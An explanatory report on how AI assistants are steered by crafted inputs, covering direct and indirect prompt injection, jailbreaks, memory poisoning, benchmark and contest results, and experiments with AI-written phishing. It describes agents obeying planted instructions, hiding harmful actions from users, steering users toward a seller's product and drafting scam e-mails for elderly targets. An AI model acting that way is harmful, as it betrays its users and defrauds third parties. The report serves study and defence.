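# How AI assistants are turned to spam, fraud and covert data gathering through crafted inputs

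## What it means to steer an assistant, and why text can do it

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers people's requests. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the support chatbots on many shops' websites. An assistant that can also act, for example by sending mail, browsing or making payments, is an agent. People direct these products by writing to them in ordinary language, so anyone else whose words reach the model can try to direct it too. A stranger can leave instructions in an e-mail or web page that the assistant will process for somebody else. Customers can type something into a company's chatbot that overrides the company's rules, and some users write prompts that get a model to do work it should refuse.

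A crafted input is text or other content, such as an image, that someone creates to make an assistant act against the interests of its user, its operator or a third person. The operator is the business or person that deploys the assistant and decides what it may do. The provider is the company that makes or hosts the underlying model. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Operators set much of what the assistant may do in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. A shop might use one to limit its chatbot to orders and returns.

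### From a request to an action

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about the agent in its Atlas browser, gives the example of a user asking an agent to go through their unread mail and sum up the main points. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, sets out the fixed pattern for what happens between the request and the summary.

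The model receives a conversation, a list of messages each labeled with its source. OpenAI's own messages are labeled "system", the operator's "developer" and the person's request "user". (Confusingly, the system prompt of a product that another business builds on OpenAI's models is a developer message.) The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a message to a tool, a program it can call for a specific task, and the tool fetches the mail. The application then adds the mail to the conversation under the label "tool" and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The model may call another tool, say to open an attachment, or it may write the summary and end its turn.

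A stranger's text can reach the assistant through a tool's result. The user may type one sentence asking for a summary of their email, but the mailbox may return forty messages, and anyone who knows the address could have written one of them. If a message says that Wednesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, the assistant only needs to include the change in its summary. But a message can also contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, and the model receives that sentence too when it generates its next step. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, such a sentence leads the agent to forward the user's tax documents.

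OpenAI produced a similar result in its own testing. An automated attacker that the company had trained placed a message in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the message, treated it as authoritative and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the case to harden the agent. It also lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and almost any web page as places where strangers' text can reach an agent.

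### Why the labels do not settle it

On paper, the rules about who may give orders are clear. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then system messages, then operators, then users. Tool results and text that a user merely quotes have "No Authority" unless someone higher up grants them some. Anthropic names three "principals" for its Claude models: itself, the operators who build on its service, and the end users. A stranger who sends an e-mail is on neither list, so the model should use the e-mail as information and take no orders from it.

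Training aims for this ranking, but OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The trouble starts with how the conversation reaches the model. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lines them up in a row with the labels as markers in between. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

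Older software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL into an ordinary web form and have the database execute it. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against expecting the same fix for language models. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate adds a line addressed to the model, the model may approve the candidate because of it. Nothing in the model marks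 that line as different from the recruiter's own instructions, which is why he thinks the weakness may never go away completely.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect a model's internal activity. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from that activity which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for the labels around them, so the probes could not learn anything from the wording. When the researchers then tested text whose style didn't match its label, style had more influence than the label. Text that sounded like a user's registered mostly as a user's, even under the "tool" label.

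Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate also rose with this internal confusion, from 2% where the probes measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. The probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most leading commercial models, and the paper's detailed case study uses a small open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. Still, these results are the most direct evidence so far that the labels are weaker inside the model than the rulebooks require.

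### The confused deputy

The mail agent is in the position of a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that someone without authority misleads into using its authority for them. The stranger cannot open the user's mailbox or send mail in the user's name, but the agent can do both, and the stranger can write to the agent. David C notes that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that, for anyone who builds with them, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

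So a good deal depends on which powers an agent combines. For theft of data, Willison names three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
- It has some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

An agent that meets all three is open to exfiltration, in which a person's data is sent to someone who has no right to it. A mail agent meets them almost by definition, because the inbox is private, strangers write to it, and the agent sends mail. People can also create the combination without noticing, by connecting one tool that reads their files and another that fetches web pages. The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since an ordinary web request can carry data out as well as an e-mail can. Willison lists more than a dozen assistants in which researchers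 had found this vulnerability, from ChatGPT to Slack's, and reports that the makers promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes stop the data from leaving, but the assistant can still mistake text it reads for instructions.

The three conditions test only for data theft. The resignation letter involved no theft, and the assistant needed only to read a stranger's text and be able to send mail. Even an assistant that can't take any actions can pass on a false summary or a fraudulent link to a person who trusts it.

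### From Twitter pranks to planted instructions

In 2022, many of the products at risk were simple applications built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A developer wrote a fixed instruction, such as "translate the following text into French", and the software added the customer's text to the end. That September, researchers at the startup Preamble published a paper on how customers could make the model ignore the instruction, and the data scientist Riley Goodside made the trick widely known on Twitter. A day later, Willison (2022) named it prompt injection, after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He hoped then for a similar fix to the one for SQL injection, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

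Within days, the public found a deployed bot to attack. Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job offers, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer people's tweets with cheerful generalities about remote work. Hundreds of people made it post nonsense and embarrassing phrases until it shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). One user got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Another got it to reveal its operator's instructions.

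The harm was the operator's embarrassment. Willison told Ars Technica that if only the person using a tool sees its output, the hack probably does not matter much. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), however, he described his amusement turning to concern, because he knew reliable defences against the older kinds of injection but none against this one.

The reassuring case depended on the same person writing the input and reading the result. Assistants that search the web or open mail also take in text written by other people, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to set out the consequences. The attacker never talks to the assistant, but leaves text where it will probably retrieve it and waits for someone else to ask a question. The paper describes how familiar categories of computer crime could be carried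 out this way, with fraud and information gathering near the top of the list. The team tested many of them on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on a mock assistant it had built.

One demonstration aimed to learn the real name of a journalist or whistle-blower who visits a certain kind of page. The planted text set this goal, and the model came up with the small talk used to pursue it. A researcher played the victim and asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about plans for the day, then about work, then whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to follow a link that would have passed the name on.

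The fraud demonstration was phishing, in which a message poses as a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or data. Bing Chat told the tester to verify an account quickly to get a free Amazon gift card. In the mock assistant, a planted e-mail made the mail program search the user's address book and forward the message to the contacts in it, whose own assistants could then pick it up. The team also showed memory poisoning, which plants a false fact or instruction in what an assistant remembers between conversations. They used a harmless payload that made the assistant talk like a pirate. After a reset the assistant behaved normally, but it talked like a pirate again when the user asked it to look up the last conversation.

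Greshake and colleagues acted as both attacker and victim and reported no success rates. They ran the mail and memory demonstrations on prepared content in software they had built. They showed that the attacks could work in early 2023, but left how often they would work, and on whom, to later research.

### Who writes the text, and who is harmed

The terms have become muddled since then, but they can be distinguished by who writes the input and whom it harms.

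In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the assistant types the crafted input to override the operator's instructions. The Remoteli.io pranksters did this, and it harmed the operator. In indirect prompt injection, someone places the input in material that the assistant reads while working for someone else, and the person harmed is usually the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the indirect form to developers who mix their own instructions with other people's data in one text, with no reliable way to keep the two separate.

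A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its provider trained it to refuse. It doesn't require text from a third party or instructions from an operator, and it may harm someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a scam letter. Willison (2024) objected to people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He worries, as he explained in the 2025 post, that developers who confuse the two will conclude that prompt injection might embarrass the provider but doesn't concern them, so they can ignore it.

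The two can occur together. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed similar text when it came from a web page.

Research on agents mostly follows this division. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and leaves out people's own misuse of AI, such as automated phishing, as "a separate literature". Someone who wants to know how much fraud assistants make possible has to read both literatures. A fraudster may not need a jailbreak, because a request for a polite business letter looks the same whoever makes it.

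Users can also lose out to the businesses around the assistant. An operator that wants its assistant to push a product doesn't need injection, because it writes the system prompt. A seller who controls only the content about its own product has less control over the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a seller could influence an assistant. An assistant running on GPT-5 helped simulated users choose among three options, and the seller of one option could add text meant for the assistant. The seller never saw the user's private details and didn't need to, because the assistant had them and used them to argue the seller's case.

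Compared with neutral content, the added text raised the share of users who chose that option by 77.4 percentage points on average in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. The option was always compatible with the user's core requirements, but sometimes worse and more expensive than the others. The "users" were language models, so the effect on real shoppers is unknown.

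| Who steers | Against whom | Usual means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | User | Indirect prompt injection | Surveillance: Bing Chat draws out a journalist's real name. Spam: a mock mail assistant sends a planted message to the user's contacts (both Greshake and colleagues) |
| Customer or member of the public | Operator | Direct prompt injection | The Remoteli.io bot posts nonsense under its operator's name (Ars Technica) |
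| User | Third persons | Jailbreak, or a request that looks innocent | Fraud: a user has a model write phishing messages to strangers |
| Operator or seller of a service | User | The system prompt, or text planted in the seller's own content | A shopping assistant argues for one seller's product (Wang and colleagues) |

Fraud can fall into more than one category, depending on who commits it. In the Bing Chat gift card fraud, an outsider targeted a user. Defending against that has little in common with defending against a user who writes scam letters, because the user is the person to protect in the first case and the culprit in the second.

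### What the evidence can show

Much of the research consists of controlled tests. Researchers build a mock mailbox or shop, plant instructions in it and count how often the assistant follows them. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the assistant do what the attacker wanted. It allows a fair comparison between models, but it holds only for the attacks that the testers thought of. Ye and colleagues point to models that scored nearly perfectly on standard tests but failed almost every time once human attackers adapted to them. A high rate is therefore stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than a low rate is that it is safe. These tests also measure only the assistant's behaviour, so researchers need experiments with people to learn whether someone then believes the message or hands over the password.

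Security researchers who try an attack on a real product test only whether it can work on that product on that day, and one success is enough to show that it can. Companies tend to fix what researchers report to them, so an old demonstration is a poor guide to the current version.

None of this shows what attackers are actually doing, so researchers also scan the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages for known phrases and checked the matches by hand. This method finds instructions that people have really planted, but misses those that don't use the known phrases. It also doesn't show whether any assistant ever acted on the instructions, so the team ran separate trials to measure how often models would follow them.

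Incident records come closest to documenting real victims, but they are incomplete. *Incident 352* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers the hijacking of the Remoteli.io bot. It lists four reports, but two of them, an academic paper and Willison's first post, originally appeared before the hijacking and described the technique, so a count of reports would make the event look better documented than it is. Only providers can see what their users type, and some publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. However, they choose which cases to publish, and they cannot count the ones they failed to notice.

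## Controlled tests of whether agents obey planted instructions

Researchers test agents in mock workplaces that contain only invented data, so nobody can get hurt. They give the agent an ordinary task and count it as hijacked if it carries out the harmful goal of an instruction planted in something it reads while working.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a framework that several later tests reuse. It has four environments: an office with mail, calendar and files; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. In each, the agent gets a set of tools and has to work out which ones to call.

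The researchers wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment. The office environment has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 pairs. The four environments together have 629 test cases. The framework has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In one banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The planted instruction goes in text that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the bill. One of the attacker's goals in the banking environment is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Goals in the other environments include emailing the user's security code to a stranger and sending a colleague a phishing link.

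After each run, a program inspects the state of the simulated bank or mailbox. One check looks for the payment the user wanted, and another looks for the transfer the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The choice of scorer affects results even when the judge isn't hijacked. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

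AgentDojo reports three numbers: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes properly under attack, and the attack success rate. A security score alone would mislead, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, and an agent can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspected this was partly because weaker models failed to complete the attacker's task.

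Scoring the user's task and the attacker's goal separately can also show that an agent did both. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 completed 79.5% of user tasks under attack, and attackers reached their goal in 23.2% of cases. These rates add up to more than 100%, so in some runs the agent completed the user's task and the attacker also succeeded.

In the original AgentDojo results, which are now dated, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in up to 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the Slack environment, where the goals included passing a phishing link to a colleague, possibly because the attacker controlled more of what the agent read there. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. No attack fully achieved the goal that combined booking an expensive hotel with emailing out the user's personal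 details.

### New attacks on the same model

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test over time because developers make their next models more resistant to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured how much this matters in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

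CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. Since the model was the same throughout, the earlier 11% reflected the age of the attacks at least as much as the strength of the model.

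CAISI also added goals closer to organised crime. In one, the agent had to send a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was due to meet. In another, it had to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The agent frequently obeyed in each new risk area.

The average success rate across five goals was 57%, but the rate varied widely between goals. The goals ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The rate for large-scale data theft was low, but CAISI warns against taking comfort from that because one such theft would do far more damage than many harmless e-mails.

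### A contest on an e-mail assistant

For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) held a public contest in which 839 people registered to attack a simulated e-mail assistant running on either Microsoft's open model Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Contestants could attack only by sending the assistant an e-mail. A simulated user then asked for a summary of recent mail or asked about a project, and the attacker won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another e-mail in the mailbox.

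The contestants made 461,640 attempts over two rounds. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and these were its results:

| Stage | E-mails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant's search | 362,000 |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Assistant called its mail tool | 7,200 |
| Right address | 6,100 |
| Right content as well | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded in full. Detectors account for much of this low rate, as they flagged another 21,400 e-mails for which the assistant had produced exactly the message the attacker wanted. If these are counted, the models obeyed in between 6% and 7% of all attempts.

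The success rate per attempt also understates what persistent attackers can achieve. Against GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level, with all the contest's defences active, about one in six of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. When a text classifier was the only defence, 60% of teams did.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting in 22.8%. On older benchmarks with stock attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 had been at most 0.2%. The comparison overstates the attackers' success, though, because they had already discarded most of their failed attempts.

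In a more recent trial, the team had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The team did not revise the attacks that failed, so an attacker who does should succeed more often.

The contest was deliberately narrow, with nearly everything in it centred on sending one e-mail. This gave the team enough attempts to compare defences, but it provides little evidence about agents that move money or browse the web.

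### Gray Swan's public contests

The security company Gray Swan pays people to break AI agents in public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on an earlier contest, describes a participant who got an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. This was direct injection, because the participant was the one talking to the assistant.

A later contest tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

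In one scenario, a user asks the assistant for any urgent e-mails. Planted text in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The answer looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

The participants succeeded in attacking every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that use tools, such as those for mail or shopping, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. CAISI helped to analyse the contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to anyone choosing a model for an agent. In separate tests, CAISI had found DeepSeek's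 models easier to trick into sending phishing e-mails than leading American models.

The 0.5% success rate is based on all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes come to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rate also excludes most cases in which the agent did the harm and then revealed it, although a user who learns of a fraudulent payment afterwards has still lost the money. Whether or not they revealed it, the most robust models carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts.

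Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. This reasoning holds for information but not for skill, because the rates average over all participants, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. When the researchers reran attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, these worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so someone who starts with a proven attack is much more likely to succeed than the contest average suggests.

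### When the seller plants the text

Those tests measure whether an agent takes an action the user never asked for. In the October 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the seller's added text changed only the advice a GPT-5 assistant gave, and the simulated users made the final choice themselves.

The team built 144 cases for each condition by combining 24 kinds of task, two user profiles and three levels of actual quality for the seller's option. In the environment with the largest effect, the share of users who chose that option rose from 9.5% with neutral text to 86.9%. The assistant recommended it in nearly every case, up from 43%. Users still chose a weak and expensive option less often than a good one.

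The seller's text had the most effect when the assistant linked the option to what it knew about the user. In a smaller check, simulated users accepted 91% of proposals that matched their needs and none that described the wrong configuration, regardless of how long the text was.

A further experiment covered 25 longer conversations about topics such as unpaid responsibilities and recurring commitments. With the planted text, full agreement rose from 8% to 24% (from two users to six). When users resisted, the assistant's next reply still supported the seller's goal 31% of the time, compared with 21% without the planted text.

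A checker like AgentDojo's might well find nothing wrong in these runs, because the agent used only the permissions it had, the seller had not changed any facts about the product, and the user agreed. This makes the study relevant to spam and covert advertising, but it also means that its gain of 77 percentage points can't be compared with an attack success rate. The researchers studied what happens once an assistant follows such text and did not try to measure how easily a seller could get it to do so.

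### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that come with a new model. Anthropic's cards show a steep improvement during 2026 and large differences between settings.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the card reported an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment. VentureBeat contrasted this with the results for an agent that operates a graphical screen, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The coding result alone would have misled a buyer about the model's safety in other settings.

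The June card covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarized the card, gives a rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

Claude Opus 5's browser agent later withstood the attacks in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more than these results support. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all of them about one time in twenty. The sample is also not random, since an attacker will look for the scenario that the testers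 missed. A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

Results from outside Anthropic are less encouraging. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes automated attacks on several open models and four versions of Google's Gemini, with the protections outside the Gemini models turned off. It concludes that even the most robust models tested remain vulnerable to the strongest attacks. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found that attacks on five open models without added defences succeeded in 10% to 49% of cases on AgentDojo.

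| Model and period | Setting | Attack success | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | AgentDojo | up to 47.7% | One try per case, with a generic attack (Debenedetti and colleagues) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested by January 2025 (history) | AgentDojo office | 11%, then 81% | Existing attacks, then attacks written for this model (CAISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 (history) | Gray Swan contest | 0.5% | Share of all attempts, mostly counting only concealed attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) |
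| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent operating a screen | 17.8%, then 78.6% | One attempt, then by the 200th, without safeguards (VentureBeat) |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied) |
| Claude Opus 5, summer 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% | After 15 attempts (The Decoder) |

The last column of numbers doesn't show a single trend. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were given the same test. CAISI's 81% can't be fairly compared with Opus 4.5's 0.5%, since CAISI tested one selected attack that worked well, while the contest's average included every participant's failed attempts. Tests also change from one card to the next. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than its predecessor, based partly on a new benchmark.

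Gray Swan shared the contest's attacks with the developers whose models they had broken, and Reflection, a company that makes open models, trained its Beam model partly on injection tasks from Gray Swan, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This is a sensible use of the data, but a model trained this way may score better on Gray Swan's tests than on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Small rates and many attempts

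If each attack on an assistant has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If planted instructions succeed only 0.1% of the time, a spammer who sends one message to each of 100,000 assistants will hijack 100 of them on average, and it doesn't matter to the spammer which ones.

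The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The results for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern, since with an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, the likelihood of at least one success would have reached nearly 100% long before the 200th attempt. An average like this combines scenarios in which the agent obeys at once with others in which it resists however often someone repeats the attack.

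Persistence can also work better than the formula suggests, because people drop what didn't work and try something else, as CAISI's team did when its success rate went from 11% to 81%. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

If 0.1% is the right rate for each assistant, the mass mailing would hijack 100 assistants on average whether or not the outcomes are independent, but independence affects how much the total varies between mailings. With independent outcomes, the total would nearly always fall between 70 and 130. But many of those assistants run the same model and receive the same words, so they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, one message in a thousand hijacks all 100,000 assistants and the other 999 hijack none. The average is still 100,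 but a provider might notice nothing for months before facing a very large incident.

### Outside the simulated office

These rates do not measure how often people attempt attacks. The contestants attacked because they had signed up for a competition that offered prizes and did not penalize failure. Estimating how many users will be hijacked in a year also requires knowing how many planted instructions their assistants encounter. Simulated mailboxes cannot provide that number because the researchers choose how many instructions to plant.

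The tests are also an uncertain guide to how finished products behave. Many run a bare model with a few tools, but a company may add filters, restrict what the agent can do, or ask the user to confirm a payment. Any of these can stop an attack after the model has obeyed the planted instruction, as the detectors did in the e-mail contest. The Gemini tests deliberately left out such protections. Tests of defences are needed to measure how much they help. The benefit can be limited, as with Opus 4.6, whose figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

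Real products can also be more exposed. Their users keep them for months, connect new accounts and let them remember things, while most test runs end after one task. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions in the surveyed literature, which runs to April 2026. Memory poisoning is one such attack. An agent could pass every test described here and still act next month on something it read today.

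## Experiments with people: scam messages and chatbots that draw out personal data

To study how people respond to a steered assistant's output, researchers must either deceive them slightly or show them scam messages openly and ask what they would do. Because of ethical rules, participants could click a link, install a harmless app or tell a chatbot about themselves, but could not lose money. The researchers themselves steered the assistants, as users or operators, so the results are more relevant to scam writing and manipulative chatbots than to hidden instructions.

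### AI and human writers of phishing e-mail

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) studied spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking, because either would have put people on their guard. A university review board approved the deception, and the team explained it to everyone afterwards.

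The researchers randomly split the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group got ordinary spam, and another got an e-mail written by human experts. For the third, an AI system using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up each person online and wrote them an individual e-mail. The fourth group got similar AI-written e-mails, but a person could correct them before they were sent. The fully automated e-mails did as well as the experts' e-mails, with 54% of recipients in each group clicking the link.

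That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were so small that one click changed a group's rate by four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single e-mail for their whole group, and a mistake made the link far longer than intended in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. The group made 13 clicks in total, so only 5 of the 13 people with the correct version (38%) clicked. Both this difference and the tie could be due to chance.

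In the comparison with spam, some of the gap probably comes from the control e-mail's worse offer. As printed in the paper, the control e-mail advertised a $320 workshop starting in February 2024, while the experts' e-mail offered research work with a deadline that November. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the paper, reports the same click rates from the same number of people, so it doesn't count as a repeat of the experiment.

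The AI did less well in a much larger experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent e-mails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. For 3,310 of them, small open models searched public web pages and wrote a personal message. A senior researcher did the same by hand for another 100, with seven minutes per person.

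| Recipients | E-mail | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| University volunteers (Heiding and colleagues) | Ordinary spam | 12% |
| | One e-mail by human experts | 54% |
| | AI, tailored to each person | 54% |
| | AI, with human corrections | 56% |
| University staff (Czybik and colleagues) | Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | AI, tailored to each person | 10.0% |
| | Human, tailored to each person | 24.2% |

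Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. However, they could send personalised e-mails only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic e-mails went to employees about whom they had found nothing. Among employees with public information, 5.6% to 7.6% of recipients clicked on generic AI-written e-mails, depending on how much information was available, and 3.3% to 6.1% clicked on generic human-written ones. Each figure comes from only about 100 people, but they suggest that personalisation multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2.

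The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI here, whereas the AI tied with the experts in 2024. Two design differences probably explain much of the discrepancy. The Braunschweig researcher tailored every message, which the earlier experts did not do, and the team used small models that run on a single machine instead of a leading commercial one. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models.

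The low click rates at Braunschweig have other causes too. The university trains its staff against phishing and had announced an exercise a week before the first e-mail. The 2024 volunteers had signed up to receive e-mails from strangers. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, and any who never opened a message couldn't have clicked on it.

The ethical arrangements also differed. The Braunschweig training was compulsory, so employees did not consent individually. The university has no American-style review board, so its administration, data protection officer and elected staff council approved the exercise. The team reviewed every e-mail by hand, removed four, and recorded clicks without names.

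### Chatbots asked to cheat older people

In 2025, Reuters worked with Harvard researcher Fred Heiding to test whether half a dozen popular chatbots would help defraud older Americans. According to the trade outlet Carrier Management (2025), reporters got help planning a simulated campaign and writing the e-mails.

Heiding and Lermen (2025) measured compliance more systematically in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They sent 40 requests to each of six models, some plain and some using simple forms of persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four, made by Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of four categories. Meta's assistant wrote one of the e-mails used in the experiment without objection, although the request openly stated that the purpose was to cheat people out of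 money.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the answers as compliant or not, and the models tested included a different version of Gemini. This may have affected the exact percentages, but it probably had little effect on the large differences between models.

The e-mails then went to 108 unpaid volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on e-mail, which a review board had approved, and each received one to three messages. The links led to a page that explained the study. Twelve people (11%) clicked. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%.

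The reporters generated several dozen e-mails and sent the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, MediaPost reports. Five of the nine drew clicks. This selection is realistic, because a criminal would do the same, but it means the result reflects the reporters' judgement as well as the chatbots' skill. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether older people would have clicked less on e-mails written by a person.

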